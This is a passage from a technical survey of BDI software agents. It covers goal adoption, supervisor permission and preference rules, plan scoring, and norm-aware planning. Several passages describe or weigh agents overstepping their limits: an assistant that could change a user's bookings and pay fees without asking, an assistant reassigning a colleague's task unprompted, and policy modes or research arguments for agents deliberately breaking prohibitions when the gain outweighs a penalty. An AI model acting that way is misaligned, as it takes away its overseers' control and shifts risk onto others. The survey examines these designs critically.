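An agent may also need to ask before it accepts a task. Myers and Yorke-Smith (2005), in *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation to an Assistive User Agent*, allow for the possibility that a user will delegate tasks that conflict with one another or are impossible. Their agent therefore distinguishes candidate goals from goals it has adopted. Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith, in *A Soft COP Model for Goal Deliberation in a BDI Agent*, observe that most BDI systems make no such distinction and simply adopt every candidate. They set four conditions that an agent's adopted goals must satisfy:

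- Self-consistency: the goals are compatible with one another. A truck cannot adopt the goals of being in two distant towns at noon.
- Coherence: the goals are also compatible with the agent's beliefs. A truck should not adopt the goal of evacuating a shelter that it believes is empty.
- Feasibility: the agent can achieve all the goals with its available plans and alongside its current intentions. Two surveys may each be possible, but not on one tank of fuel.
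- Reasonableness: the goals make sense in view of what the agent believes and is already doing.

A request can satisfy the first three conditions and still be a mistake. In one example, a user asks her assistant to buy a laptop, forgets, and asks again the next day. The agent may be able to buy both laptops, but few office workers need two, so it should check with her before buying the second. To recognise this, the agent needs background knowledge about what its user is likely to want, since the same request might be reasonable from someone who worked in procurement.

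If a new goal fails one of the conditions, Thangarajah and colleagues' agent can reject it, but it can also suspend, change or drop an existing goal, or adopt another goal that would make the new one possible. They object to treating adoption as a filter, as Bratman and colleagues did in their outline, because a filter gives too much weight to existing goals.

They illustrate this with a user who asks her assistant to arrange a trip to a conference in Europe. The assistant is already buying her a laptop and booking another conference, and she cannot afford all three. She has told it not to drop anything it has started, and gave the European trip high priority. The agent treats the choice as an optimisation problem and scores possible combinations of goals against her advice and priorities. It decides to shorten her stay at the other conference and apply for a travel grant, and will adopt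 the goal of the European trip if the grant is awarded.

Shortening the stay incurs a cancellation charge, which the agent ignores because its simple scoring rule leaves out the cost of changing an intention. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that the agent consult its user when it cannot identify a clearly best option. But here one option does score best, so the agent could cut short the user's trip and pay the charge without asking her. Requiring permission to change travel bookings would prevent this, because the requirement applies however confident the agent is. Thangarajah and colleagues present the model without testing it, and say experiments are needed to establish whether it is practical for an agent to solve such a problem while it runs.

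### Acting unprompted

SRI used the delegation model in the Project Execution Assistant, which was part of CALO, a large project to develop an office assistant that learns. The assistant's task manager runs on SPARK. A user decides what needs doing and which tasks to hand over, and the assistant works on those fairly independently. She can restrict it with the same two kinds of rule as in TRAC, for instance by requiring permission for any meeting after five o'clock or by keeping the choice of flights for herself.

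The assistant also reminds the user of commitments, warns her about problems, and comments on requests that seem unwise, all without being asked. Its designers reasoned that when she is overloaded, the software may have better information about her deadlines and budget than she does. A mistaken warning takes only a moment of her attention, so the assistant can safely warn her without permission. Spending money or changing other people's work needs more caution.

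In the designers' scenario for how the assistant should behave, a user asks it to register her for a conference. It warns her that she is short of travel funds and suggests cancelling another trip, postponing a laptop purchase or applying for a grant. She chooses the grant and tells it to go ahead. The assistant asks her company to pay the fee in advance, as she prefers, but no confirmation arrives. As the deadline approaches, it recommends using her own credit card and waits for her agreement before paying. Later, when her reimbursement is overdue, it emails the travel office without asking her.

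In the same scenario, a colleague falls behind in preparing two demonstrations for a visitor, and the assistant gives one of them to someone else. The part of the system that reassigns work is designed to first ask the colleague whether they will finish on time, and to reassign the task if they say no or do not answer soon enough. Like Friday, it weighs the harm that waiting could do against the risk of acting too soon, but here a colleague who was too busy to reply could lose a task they were about to finish.

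By 2007, the designers had done only informal user studies of parts of the assistant. It could send real emails and change real calendars, but it only simulated purchases and conference registrations, so a user who let it act alone was not yet risking money.

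## How a supervisor's preferences change the choice of plan

Permission and consultation requirements involve the supervisor in a decision when it comes up. She can also tell the agent in advance how she would like it to decide, then let it decide alone. Myers and Morley call such an instruction a strategy preference rule. Like a permission requirement, it pairs an agent context with an activity specification, but here the activity specification describes the plan instances she recommends. When the agent's state matches the context, the agent should choose one of those plan instances.

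Preference rules also let a supervisor influence what a truck does after she refuses a plan, because they affect how it ranks the alternatives. If she won't let it abandon its survey, for example, it turns to the plan it ranked next.

### Recommending a plan or a value

Some rules select among plans. One example tells agents to try asking relief organisations about towns on the west coast before sending vehicles there, which favours the plan Ask over the plan Visit. Another tells them to adopt medical emergencies that affect more than five people. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

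```
agent context
  current goal:  respond to a task
  constraint:    the task is medical and affects
                 more than 5 people

recommended plan instances
  feature:       Adopt
```

Other rules restrict the values of variables. Myers and Morley give the example of using helicopters only for surveys in sectors that trucks are unlikely to reach for more than a week. They state it in English, but a supervisor could write it as:

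```
agent context
  current goal:  survey a place in a sector that trucks
                 should be able to reach within a week

recommended plan instances
  role:          Vehicle
  constraint:    Vehicle is not a helicopter
```

This rule keeps helicopters away from places that trucks can reach, but it doesn't require anyone to send a helicopter to a cut-off sector. It would mainly concern the coordinator, because each of the other agents controls only its own vehicle.

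A single rule can both recommend a task and set its priority. In 2001, Myers and Morley wrote one that recommends that a truck respond to a medical emergency if it affects more than ten people and its severity exceeds the priority of the truck's current task. The rule also gives the new task a priority equal to the emergency's severity. An emergency of severity 8 thus becomes a task of priority 8, and a later request of priority 5 would not justify interrupting it.

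Some instructions don't fit this form. For instance, an instruction to keep two trucks within 15 miles of headquarters requires the trucks to cooperate, since no truck can tell from its own plans whether it may leave. Myers and Morley did not cover rules for the whole community of agents, which they left to future work.

### Rules as a filter

In Myers and Morley's original semantics, preference rules act as a filter. On each cycle, the interpreter finds the applicable plan instances for the current goal and the rules whose contexts match the agent's state. It removes every instance that violates one of those rules and chooses among the rest as usual. For example, if an idle truck receives a medical emergency affecting eight people, Immediate-Response and Ignore-Response are both applicable. Ignore-Response violates the rule about emergencies, so the interpreter removes it and the truck responds.

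A filter turns every preference into a prohibition. The rule about relief organisations is about what to try first, but a filter would remove Visit whenever the rule applied. The truck would then lose its fallback, as it does when a programmer makes a context condition too narrow.

The filter can also remove every plan. If the truck is busy with survey-12 when the emergency arrives, its applicable plans are Delay-Response and Ignore-Response. The rule about emergencies removes Ignore-Response but not Delay-Response, which has the feature Adopt. The truck therefore records the emergency as pending and continues its survey. The supervisor, who wanted a prompt response, adds a rule against delaying medical emergencies. Now the filter removes both plans, so the truck doesn't even record the emergency. This breaks no rule, because the truck chose no plan and the semantics prohibits only choosing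 a plan that violates a rule.

An agent could instead ignore its preferences when no available action satisfies them. Visser, Thangarajah and colleagues (2015) mention such an approach for the language GOAL in *Preference-based reasoning in BDI agent systems*. Both plans would then be available to the truck again, but it would have no reason to prefer recording the emergency to ignoring it.

### Contradictory rules and blocked plans

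Two rules contradict each other if no response to a goal can satisfy both. One might recommend a plan that the other prohibits, or they might recommend different plans when the agent may adopt only one, or different values for the same variable. For example, a supervisor who wants trucks to ask relief organisations first might also have told them to visit any town that has not reported for two days. A truck cannot begin by both asking the organisations about a silent town on the west coast and visiting it. Myers and Morley call these direct conflicts. An agent can detect them easily because they are incompatible recommendations for the same goal.

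The busy truck's two rules are compatible, since an idle truck could satisfy both with Immediate-Response. That plan is relevant to the emergency, but its context condition fails because the truck is working on a survey. Myers and Morley call this a situated conflict, in which the rules would recommend a plan but the agent's current activity or the state of the world makes it inapplicable. The supervisor cannot find such a conflict by checking her rules against each other.

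A direct conflict requires a way to decide which rule matters more. A situated conflict may also require the agent to change what it is doing. Sometimes the agent can't, for instance if a helicopter needs good weather.

### Scoring the plans

To settle direct conflicts, Myers and Morley have the supervisor give each rule *q* a priority *w*(*q*). The agent then scores each plan instance *p* by adding up the priorities of the rules it satisfies and subtracting those of the rules it violates:

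score(*p*) = Σ *w*(*q*) over the rules *p* satisfies − Σ *w*(*q*) over the rules *p* violates

Suppose the rule to adopt the emergency has priority 5 and the rule not to delay it has priority 4. Delay-Response satisfies the first rule and violates the second, so it scores 5 − 4 = 1. Ignore-Response does the reverse and scores −1. The truck therefore chooses Delay-Response and at least keeps the emergency in memory. Likewise, for a west-coast town, Visit would score lower than Ask but would remain available if Ask failed.

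If *W* is the total priority of all the rules and *V*(*p*) is the total priority of the rules that plan *p* violates, then *p* satisfies rules worth *W* − *V*(*p*), and its score is (*W* − *V*(*p*)) − *V*(*p*) = *W* − 2*V*(*p*). Since *W* is the same for every plan, the agent always picks the plan whose violated rules have the lowest total priority. Rules whose contexts don't match the situation don't affect the choice, because every plan satisfies them trivially.

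### Building a plan that frees the truck

If both available plans are poor, scoring can only pick the better one. To give the agent more options, Myers and Morley let it combine plans from its library into what they call a proactive plan.

The agent begins with a relevant plan whose context condition is not fully met, such as Immediate-Response. For each part of the condition that fails, it looks for a resolution plan, which is a plan whose purpose is to make that part true. TIGER has two resolution plans for making a vehicle available. Resolve-by-Delay pauses the current task and marks it as pending, and Resolve-by-Termination ends the task and marks it as ignored. If the agent finds an applicable resolution plan for every missing part, it puts their steps before those of the original plan. With Resolve-by-Delay, the result is:

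```
Proactive-Immediate-Response-Delay
  trigger:            (task t)
  context condition:  (doing t0)
  body:               (pause t0);
                      {+(available), -(doing t0), +(pending t0)};
                      {-(available), +(doing t)}; (do t)
  features: Adopt, DelayCurrent
  roles:    NewTask = t, CurrentTask = t0
```

The truck pauses the survey, briefly becomes available, and then takes on the emergency. The new plan keeps the features and roles of both its sources, so the supervisor's rules can refer to its effects on both the old task and the new one. Its context condition contains only things the truck already believes, so the plan is certain to be applicable in the current cycle.

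The version with Resolve-by-Termination has the feature DropCurrent instead of DelayCurrent. Its printed listing omits the final step (do t), so a truck following it would abandon the survey and record that it was dealing with the emergency, but never go there. The definition of a proactive plan includes this step, so the omission is an error in the listing.

Under the definition, the agent runs all the resolution plans in parallel if several conditions fail. The definition doesn't require the agent to check whether one resolution plan undoes what another has achieved.

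With so few plans, a designer could write the two combinations into the library. But if 20 plans in a larger library needed a free vehicle and there were two ways of freeing one, the designer would have to write 40 combined plans instead of two resolution plans. The designer could also make becoming available a subgoal within Immediate-Response. But then the truck would choose Immediate-Response first and find a way to free itself afterwards, so it could not use the supervisor's rules to weigh the harm to the survey when deciding whether to respond.

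A proactive plan contains only steps that the designers wrote, so it stays within the library, though possibly nobody has tested that combination of steps. Resolution plans also need clean-up steps, like those in an abort-method. In Myers and Morley's example, a truck that has to stop after picking up emergency supplies should at least leave them at a local depot. In the worst case, every situation would need its own recovery method. TIGER's designers wrote the recovery methods by hand, which was manageable because its tasks have few parts.

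### Three tests before an interruption

A truck that could always free itself might never finish anything. TIGER therefore considers a proactive plan only if it passes three tests:

- The current task is not nearly complete. The agent estimates the time remaining and compares it with a fixed threshold.
- The new task's priority is at least as high as the current task's.
- At least one of the supervisor's rules applies to the situation and matches the proactive plan.

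The third test is meant to let the truck interrupt a task only when its supervisor's guidance supports doing so. Read literally, the test is easy to pass, because a rule against dropping the current task matches any plan without the feature DropCurrent, including one that postpones the task. A rule the supervisor wrote to protect surveys could therefore help justify interrupting them.

The second test also has a weakness, because a new task needs only equal priority to displace the current one. Four emergencies of priority 9 could arrive one after another, and the truck might postpone each for the next. Only the time threshold would prevent this. A stricter sample policy elsewhere in the same paper allows an agent to change its current activities only if the new task has a higher priority than the old one and the cost of recovery is below 0.5.

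Myers and Morley intended to replace the fixed tests with policies like this, which a supervisor could edit. They considered two other approaches. A single function that weighed every advantage and drawback would be fully automatic, but its designer would have to put quantities as different as priority and recovery cost on one scale. Asking the supervisor about every conflict would avoid that difficulty, but could overwhelm her if there were many. With policies, the agent could settle the conflicts they covered and ask her about the rest.

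### A busy truck and a medical emergency

The whole procedure can be followed through one case. A truck is doing survey-12, which has priority 4 and about three hours left, when it receives a medical emergency of priority 9 that affects eight people. Its supervisor has given it four rules for such emergencies, with these illustrative priorities:

- adopt the emergency (5);
- do not delay it (4);
- do not drop the current task (3);
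- do not postpone the current task (1).

An idle truck could satisfy all four rules with Immediate-Response. The busy truck has only Delay-Response and Ignore-Response, and each violates a rule, so the filter would leave it with no plan.

The truck builds its two proactive plans and applies the tests. Three hours is well above any sensible threshold, 9 is higher than 4, and the rule about adopting the emergency matches both plans. The truck therefore has four candidates to score:

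| Plan | Adopt (5) | Do not delay (4) | Do not drop current task (3) | Do not postpone current task (1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone the survey and respond | +5 | +4 | +3 | −1 | 11 |
| Terminate the survey and respond | +5 | +4 | −3 | +1 | 7 |
| Delay-Response | +5 | −4 | +3 | +1 | 5 |
| Ignore-Response | −5 | +4 | +3 | +1 | 3 |

The truck postpones the survey and responds at once. Each of the four candidates violates one rule, so the filter would have removed them all. Widening the choice would therefore not have been enough without the scores.

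If the survey had been ten minutes from completion, the proactive plans would probably have failed the first test. The truck would have chosen Delay-Response and dealt with the emergency after the survey. Because the tests come before the scoring, the supervisor could not have changed this by raising the priority of adopting emergencies, even to 100.

Ignore-Response earns four points for not delaying the response to the emergency, because a plan that ignores a task doesn't have the feature Delay. If the supervisor wanted prompt responses and raised that rule's priority from 4 to 6, Ignore-Response would score 5 and Delay-Response 3, so a truck close to finishing its survey would ignore the emergency. She could avoid this by rewriting the rule to recommend plans that have the feature Adopt and lack the feature Delay, so that ignoring the emergency would also violate it.

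Myers and Morley implemented their method in TIGER but report no measurements of it, such as how often conflicts arose, how long they took to resolve, or whether supervisors agreed with the results. The implementation shows that the method can run in a small domain, but not that people can write rules and priorities that produce what they want.

### When minor rules outvote a major one

Adding up priorities can let several minor rules outweigh an important one. Suppose the supervisor adds three rules against interrupting surveys, each with priority 2: one for surveys the operations manager requested, one for surveys due that day, and one for towns without radio contact. All three apply to survey-12. Postponing the survey now violates rules worth 7, and terminating it violates rules worth 9, while Delay-Response still violates only the rule against delay, worth 4. The truck therefore leaves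 eight people waiting, even though each new rule has half the priority of the rule against delay.

The three new rules partly overlap, since each gives a reason to think the survey is important, but the truck counts them separately. Padgham and Singh describe the same problem in their scheme for assigning values to plans. In their example, an airline earns 4 points for a good overall rating, 5 for good food and 6 for comfortable seats. An airline with a good rating and good food scores 9 and beats one with only comfortable seats, even though comfort has the highest value. If the qualities overlap, it may be better to use only the highest value that applies, and the comfortable airline then wins by 6 to 5.

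A truck could adapt this by comparing only the most important rule that each plan violates. It would then postpone the survey, because postponing it violates no rule with a priority above 2. But it would also prefer a plan that violated ten rules of priority 3 to one that violated a single rule of priority 4.

Padgham and Singh also have the agent ignore a general condition when a more specific one applies. Myers and Morley's formula counts both conditions, so a supervisor who writes an exception to a general rule has to give the exception a higher priority for it to have any effect.

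Padgham and Singh concede that values set by hand are hard to choose and keep track of, but they consider this acceptable because a goal seldom has more than five types of plan. That defence is weaker for a supervisor's rules, which can accumulate during a long mission and affect many goals at once. But the supervisor can change her rules without editing any plans, whereas Padgham and Singh store each plan's values in the plan itself.

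Another way to protect important rules is to rank them, so that a lower rule only breaks ties between plans that do equally well on every rule above it. TIGER's 2001 prototype similarly used an order among the rules to settle direct conflicts. With the emergency rules ranked, the truck would discard Ignore-Response, then Delay-Response, then the plan that terminates the survey. It would then postpone the survey, however many minor rules the supervisor added below the emergency rules. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a BDI-style agent that ranks tasks by Asimov's three laws of robotics. They verified that it chose a task violating the third law only when every alternative violated the first or second.

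A supervisor can also produce a strict ranking with the scoring formula by doubling the priority at each rank. With priorities of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each rule outweighs all those below it combined. Ten rules would need priorities up to 512, and she would have to renumber some of them whenever she inserted a new one. Strict ranking itself has a drawback, because a rule only slightly more important than the ten beneath it outweighs all ten together.

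Designers of language-model agents face the same choice. In *SimGuide*, Shah (2026) divides a user's preferences into contexts such as work and family. The agent first removes plans that violate hard constraints, then scores the rest in each context by adding up weights. It should apply the contexts in rank order, so if work ranks above family, no amount of family preference outweighs a work preference. Shah assumes that at least one plan satisfies all the hard constraints, so *SimGuide* does not cover the case in which TRAC's filter fails.

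Unlike Myers and Morley, Shah measured how much a rule for resolving conflicts helps. The agents received the user's preferences divided into ranked contexts, with an instruction to settle conflicts by the ranking. They did not run the ranking as an algorithm. Across 47 planning tasks, removing the instruction lowered the score for following the user's preferences by up to 0.209 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing the preferences into contexts by itself made no detectable difference. With GPT-4o, a single merged profile with the same instruction scored 0.788, against 0.793 for separate contexts. GPT-4o also assigned the scores, including those for its own plans. When a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated a sample of the plans, its scores differed from GPT-4o's by 0.243 on average, but both models put the main methods in the same order.

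### Effects further down the tree

A preference rule applies to the plans for one goal at a time, so it can't account for what those plans lead to. Suppose a supervisor tells a truck to avoid heuristic routes. When the truck chooses between asking about a town and visiting it, neither plan has the feature Heuristic, so the rule doesn't affect the choice. If the truck chooses to visit and then has no time to compute an optimal route, it has to violate the rule or give up the visit, which it could have avoided by asking.

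Two rules can also conflict through their later effects alone. A supervisor might want trucks to finish surveys by their deadlines and to postpone surveys rather than drop them. A truck can follow the second rule each time an emergency arrives and still miss every deadline. Myers and Morley call these indirect conflicts and set them aside, because handling them would require an agent to predict how its plans will interact. Their method scores the available plans only on their features and roles, so a plan that will fail in an hour can still get the highest score.

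Visser and colleagues criticise Myers and Morley's preferences for being tied so closely to the local choice of plan. In their own system, users state preferences about the properties of a result, such as the airline or the class of hotel, without knowing which plans the agent has. The agent passes summaries of these properties up the goal-plan tree. For example, the agent chooses between the flight plan and the train plan before it chooses an airline, but the flight plan's summary shows that it can lead to a Qantas booking. The agent can therefore choose the flight plan for a user who wants to fly with Qantas.

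The agent also uses preferences to order subgoals when the designer has not specified an order. If a user would like to travel by train and spend the savings on a better hotel, the agent has to book the train first to know how much money is left.

Using summaries takes less computation than working out every possible future in advance, which Visser and colleagues consider infeasible because the number of futures grows so quickly. But summaries are less certain, since the Qantas flight may be full by the time the agent tries to book it. Visser and colleagues implemented the method in Jadex and illustrate it with case studies of a holiday booking agent. The method doesn't choose values for a plan's variables or decide whether to respond to an event, so a supervisor who wanted to reserve helicopters for certain surveys, or have trucks ignore minor emergencies, would still need rules like Myers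 and Morley's.

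## How outside rules forbid, require or penalise actions

Agents have to follow rules set by other people as well as their supervisor's. A truck carrying aid is subject to traffic law, the police may close a road, and the relief operation may require every vehicle to report before it enters a flooded area. These outside rules, called norms, permit, prohibit or require something, often with a penalty for breaking them.

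Designers can make an agent follow norms in two ways. They can give the norms to the agent, which considers them when it chooses a plan. The agent then needs a record of each norm, a way to predict whether a plan will break it, and a way to weigh it against its goals. Alternatively, designers can put a separate monitor between the agent and the world to block actions that break a norm. The monitor only needs the agent to send every action through it, but it has to recognise each action from outside the agent.

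### Norms that limit a plan's variables

A stored plan leaves some values open, and a norm can narrow them without anyone rewriting the plan. Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*, proposed this approach in 2011. One of their examples is a plan for setting up a refugee camp at position (X, Y). The agent gathers intelligence about the site, clears it or has another organisation clear it, and then builds the camp and its roads. A norm for this plan might be:

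```
obligation:  selfClear(X, Y)  with  X ≤ 8 and Y = 2
```

If the agent clears the site itself, it must choose a position within these limits, but this does not oblige it to clear anything. A prohibition rules out a range of values in the same way, and a permission makes an exception to an obligation or prohibition.

A permission can excuse more than its author intended. Suppose an obligation requires X < 30 and Y = 20, and a permission allows X < 40. Under Oren and colleagues' definitions, an action that satisfies the permission breaks no norm. Because this permission places no limit on Y, the agent may choose any Y, even though the permission appears to relax only the limit on X.

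Norms also come into force and lapse as the agent acts. Gathering intelligence at a site, for instance, might create the obligation about clearing it. The agent therefore searches through the possible ways of carrying out its plan. For each action, it considers every subset of the applicable norms that it could comply with. It adds up the gains from complying, subtracts the losses from breaking norms, using permissions and performing the actions, and chooses the course with the highest total. Since *n* norms have 2<sup>*n*</sup> subsets, ten applicable norms give 1,024 subsets for a single action.

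Oren and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that clears bombs from a grid. The agent gained 10 points for exploding a bomb and 5 for picking one up. It lost 100 for causing an explosion within one square of itself and 1 for moving onto a dangerous bomb. When dangerous bombs surround it, an agent that must obey every norm never moves, but one that may break norms steps onto one bomb and explodes the bomb on the opposite side, which is now two squares away. It loses 1 point, gains 10, and can then continue clearing bombs.

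The two agents behaved differently only in situations like this one, so the freedom to break norms helped only slightly over randomly generated grids. Both took about 13 seconds to choose each action on a 2.4 GHz computer, because the program evaluated every way of executing the plan. The search can stop early and return the best course found so far, which would save time but might miss a better one.

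### Simulating a plan before adopting it

Obligations can also require the agent to do something, as in ordinary speech. *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, by Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, presents a BDI interpreter from 2015 that handles such obligations. Each norm has a condition that activates it and another that ends it. The agent must fulfil an obligation before it expires and observe a prohibition for as long as it lasts.

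Their example is a plan for a flood:

```
trigger:            flooding in area X reaches medium
context condition:  X is high-risk; Y and Z are not; Y < Z
body:               isolate(X); evacuate(X, Y); deploy(Z, X)
```

The agent isolates area X, moves its people to area Y, and sends emergency services to X from area Z. One norm prohibits evacuating people into an unsafe area. Another requires emergency services to come from nearby, which here means from one of areas X + 1 to X + 3. If area 1 floods and areas 2 to 5 are not high-risk, the plan has six applicable instances. The interpreter scores each by the number of norms it fulfils minus the number it breaks:

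| Evacuate to | Deploy from | Obeys the ban on unsafe areas? | Deploys from nearby? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | No | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | No | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | No | No | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | Yes | No | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | Yes | No | 0 |

The agent therefore evacuates people to area 3 and sends help from area 4. A context condition could not easily have excluded area 2, because area 2 is safe when the agent chooses the plan and becomes unsafe only when the agent isolates area 1. The interpreter detects this by simulating each instance and updating the beliefs and norms after every action. This takes less work than planning from scratch, because the simulation covers only the steps of the stored plan.

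The simulation needs a description of each action's effects, which most BDI interpreters lack. It also assumes that every action succeeds. If a truck has to leave its planned route because a bridge has collapsed, it may break a norm that the simulation did not check.

The full formula also includes the value of the plan's goal:

utility = base value + (norms fulfilled × *w*<sub>f</sub>) − (norms broken × *w*<sub>v</sub>)

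The weights *w*<sub>f</sub> and *w*<sub>v</sub> are the same for all norms, so moving people into an unsafe area with help close by scores 0, and so does moving them to a safe area with help from slightly too far away. Like SRI's formula for ranking plans, this formula needs a separate weight for each norm if some norms matter more than others. A designer who wants strict obedience can set the base values and *w*<sub>f</sub> to zero and reject every plan with a negative score.

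An earlier interpreter, Normative AgentSpeak(L), instead suppressed plans that would break a prohibition. Meneguzzi and colleagues object that its norms could apply only to a very specific instance of a plan or to every instance. To stop evacuations into area 2, a designer would have had to ban many instances one by one or give up the evacuation plan entirely.

### A language for writing policies

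When many norms apply at once, some will be general rules and others exceptions. Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo designed the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL) in 2008 to express both. A strict rule has no exceptions. A default rule, marked "normally", gives way to any strict rule that contradicts it, and to another default if the author has given that default priority. A policy for trucks might contain:

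```
d1: normally not permitted(enter(A))  if flooded(A)
d2: normally permitted(enter(A))      if rescue_in(A)
prefer(d2, d1)
```

If an area is flooded and someone there needs rescuing, both conditions hold. The last line gives d2 priority, so the truck may enter.

A program translates the policy into rules for a solver, which looks for answer sets, or collections of conclusions that the rules jointly support. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) explains how answer sets reveal faults in a policy. A policy is consistent if it has at least one answer set in every possible state of the world, and categorical, or unambiguous, if it always has exactly one. Without the last line, the example would have two answer sets for a rescue in a flooded area, one permitting entry and one prohibiting it, so the policy would be consistent but ambiguous. If both rules were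 strict, they would contradict each other and there would be no answer set.

An unambiguous policy can still fail to cover an action. The example policy neither permits nor prohibits entering a dry area where nobody needs rescuing. AOPL therefore distinguishes between actions that a policy explicitly permits, those it explicitly prohibits, and those it does not cover.

The original language did not connect permissions with obligations, so a policy could require and prohibit the same action at once. In *APIA*, Meyer and Inclezan (2021) treat this as an error, and they let an obligation not to do something override a default permission to do it.

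### Choosing how strictly to obey

APIA stands for Architecture for Policy-aware Intentional Agents. Its agents have goals and persistent intentions, as other BDI agents do. They store some sequences of actions in advance and compute others when needed. The person who controls the agent chooses how strictly it follows the permissions and prohibitions in its policy:

| Mode | Takes actions the policy leaves open? | Takes prohibited actions? |
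|---|---|---|
| Paranoid | Never | Never |
| Cautious | If nothing better achieves the goal | Never |
| Subordinate | Freely | Never |
| Best effort | If nothing better achieves the goal | If nothing better achieves the goal |
| Subordinate when possible | Freely | If nothing better achieves the goal |
| Utilitarian | Freely | Freely |

A separate setting covers obligations. For example, an agent set to "permit omissions" can skip a required action if it has no other way to reach its goal, but it never does something it is obliged not to do.

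Meyer and Inclezan illustrate the modes with Alice, an agent who wants to greet Bob. She has a stored plan for reaching his room, which is through three doors. Her policy permits her to greet him if he is not busy, or if he is busy and she has knocked. Just before the last door, she observes that he has started working. The policy does not cover greeting a busy person without knocking. In utilitarian mode, she greets him anyway. In paranoid or best-effort mode, she stops the stored plan and makes a new one in which she knocks first.

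If Bob is also Alice's supervisor, a strict rule prohibits her from disturbing him. Paranoid Alice then waits until circumstances change, while best-effort Alice greets him anyway because no permitted plan achieves her goal.

The agent can include an action that its policy prohibits or leaves open only by adding an explicit "ignore" step to its plan. In the modes that prefer compliance, the solver uses as few of these steps as possible. The steps also record where the agent departed from its policy. But the solver counts each departure equally, so greeting a busy supervisor counts as much as any other prohibited action.

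### Putting a price on each violation

Harders and Inclezan introduced a simpler set of modes in 2023. A Safe agent prefers plans with the highest share of explicitly permitted actions, then the shortest of those. A Normal agent reverses this order. Neither takes prohibited actions. A Risky agent ignores the policy and looks for the shortest plan. Tummala and Inclezan object that the Risky mode treats all short plans as equal, however serious their violations, and they extend AOPL so that each rule can carry a penalty.

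One test domain is a small street network with 14 numbered locations. The penalty for speeding ranges from 1 to 3 points, with 3 for exceeding the limit by 20 mph or more. The penalty is 2 points for rolling past a stop sign and 3 points each for entering a "Do not enter" road, crossing on a red light, failing to stop for pedestrians and moving when a school bus has stopped.

The paper gives three plans that a Risky agent might use to drive from location 6 to location 1. It does not score them, but its penalties give these totals if the agent otherwise drives legally:

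| Route | Violations | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 4, 3, 1, with a green light | Fails to stop for pedestrians (3) | 3 |
| 6, 5, 4, 3, 1, with a red light | Fails to stop for pedestrians (3), crosses on red (3) | 6 |
| 6, 8, 7, 2, 1, at 65 mph on the last road, where the limit is 45 | Enters a "Do not enter" road (3), speeds by 20 mph (3) | 6 |
| 6, 8, 7, 2, 1, at 45 mph on the last road | Enters a "Do not enter" road (3) | 3 |

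A Risky agent could choose any of these, because each takes four drives. Penalties rule out the 6-point versions but leave a tie between driving through people crossing the street and entering a road the wrong way. Tummala and Inclezan therefore raise the penalty for endangering pedestrians or schoolchildren, for example to 50 points, and add a constraint that rejects any plan incurring it. The agent then has to take the last route in the table. Where every option would harm someone, the controller can replace the constraint with an instruction to minimise such actions.

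Their agent also takes travel time into account. In emergency mode it minimises time first and penalties second, and in non-emergency mode it does the reverse. For a trip from location 6 to location 10, the paper gives both results:

- In emergency mode, the agent drives through locations 8, 7 and 9 in 30 time units. It enters a "Do not enter" road and exceeds the limit by at least 20 mph on all four roads, which costs 5 × 3 = 15 points.
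- In non-emergency mode, it takes a longer route, waits for a school bus, and arrives after 67 time units with no penalty.

By the paper's figures, driving the shorter route within the speed limits would take 55 time units and incur 3 penalty points. Many people would consider this a sensible compromise, but an agent would not choose it in either mode, because each mode puts one measure strictly ahead of the other. Tummala and Inclezan also suggest a mode that minimises penalties within a time limit. With a limit of 60 units, an agent in that mode could choose the compromise.

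The new framework was compared with Harders and Inclezan's in two domains. The first has nine rooms with locked doors, fires and contamination. Over 14 scenarios, both frameworks found plans of the same length, but the new one took less than half a second per plan and the old one took between 2.3 and 3.4 seconds. In the second domain, a street network, the new framework was slower, taking about 4 to 6 seconds with six possible speeds and 13 to 19 seconds with eleven, while the old one never took more than 2 seconds. A later version of the new framework, which ignores rules about actions the agent cannot physically take at that moment, cut the times to between 2.6 and 6 seconds.

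The extra time in the street network went largely into choosing speeds. The old framework's Normal agent sometimes drove at 5 mph where the limit was 25, because it measured plans in steps rather than minutes. In one emergency scenario, the old Risky agent drove past pedestrians in a two-step plan, while the new agent added a step to stop for them. These are clear improvements, but Tummala and Inclezan judge plans by time, penalties and harm to people, which only their framework was designed to optimise. They also chose the penalties for illustration, and say that experts in ethics and traffic regulation should set them in practice.

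This agent uses a solver to build each plan by searching through possible sequences of actions, rather than selecting from a plan library, so its running times are little guide to the speed of a BDI agent that chooses among stored plans. Such an agent could score its plan instances with the same penalties, as Meneguzzi and colleagues' interpreter scores them with weights. It would have fewer options to compare, but it could find a plan with a low penalty only if its designers had written one.

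### Whether an agent should break a rule knowingly

Researchers disagree about whether to build agents that can choose to break rules. Meneguzzi and colleagues argue for it with the example of a team of autonomous vehicles at a disaster, whose norms include permitted altitudes for aircraft and the laws of the sea for boats. They think it desirable for some vehicles to break these norms to rescue a critically ill survivor. Tummala and Inclezan also argue for such agents, and add that policymakers could use them to simulate how people will respond to a regulation. They contrast their work with research on agents that always comply, and count Oren and colleagues' agent among these, although it breaks a norm to escape the bombs.

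In *The Goal after Tomorrow*, Pardo and Straßer (2024) propose that agents required to meet ethical or legal standards should reason about goals and norms offline, before they act. Their reason is that when an agent revises its goals and plans while acting, even partly carrying out such a plan can lead to a violation that the agent could have foreseen.

A penalty also lets an agent break a rule whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. If reaching a town is worth 20 points to a truck and entering a closed road loses it 3, it will use the closed road to get there every time, even if the people who closed the road meant that nobody should use it. The supervisor gains from the faster trip, while the risk falls on whoever is on the road. It therefore matters whether the penalties reflect the real harm and who decides that a situation is urgent. In Tummala and Inclezan's framework, the controller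 sets the emergency mode, so the agent cannot excuse its own violations by declaring an emergency.

Strict obedience is not always possible. If one norm requires a truck to deliver medicine by noon and another closes the only road, the truck will break a norm whether it drives or stays where it is. Even a designer who wants an obedient agent has to decide which norm it should break in such a case. The designer could make a few norms absolute, as Tummala and Inclezan do for pedestrians, attach penalties to minor ones, and require the agent to ask its supervisor before breaking any of the rest.

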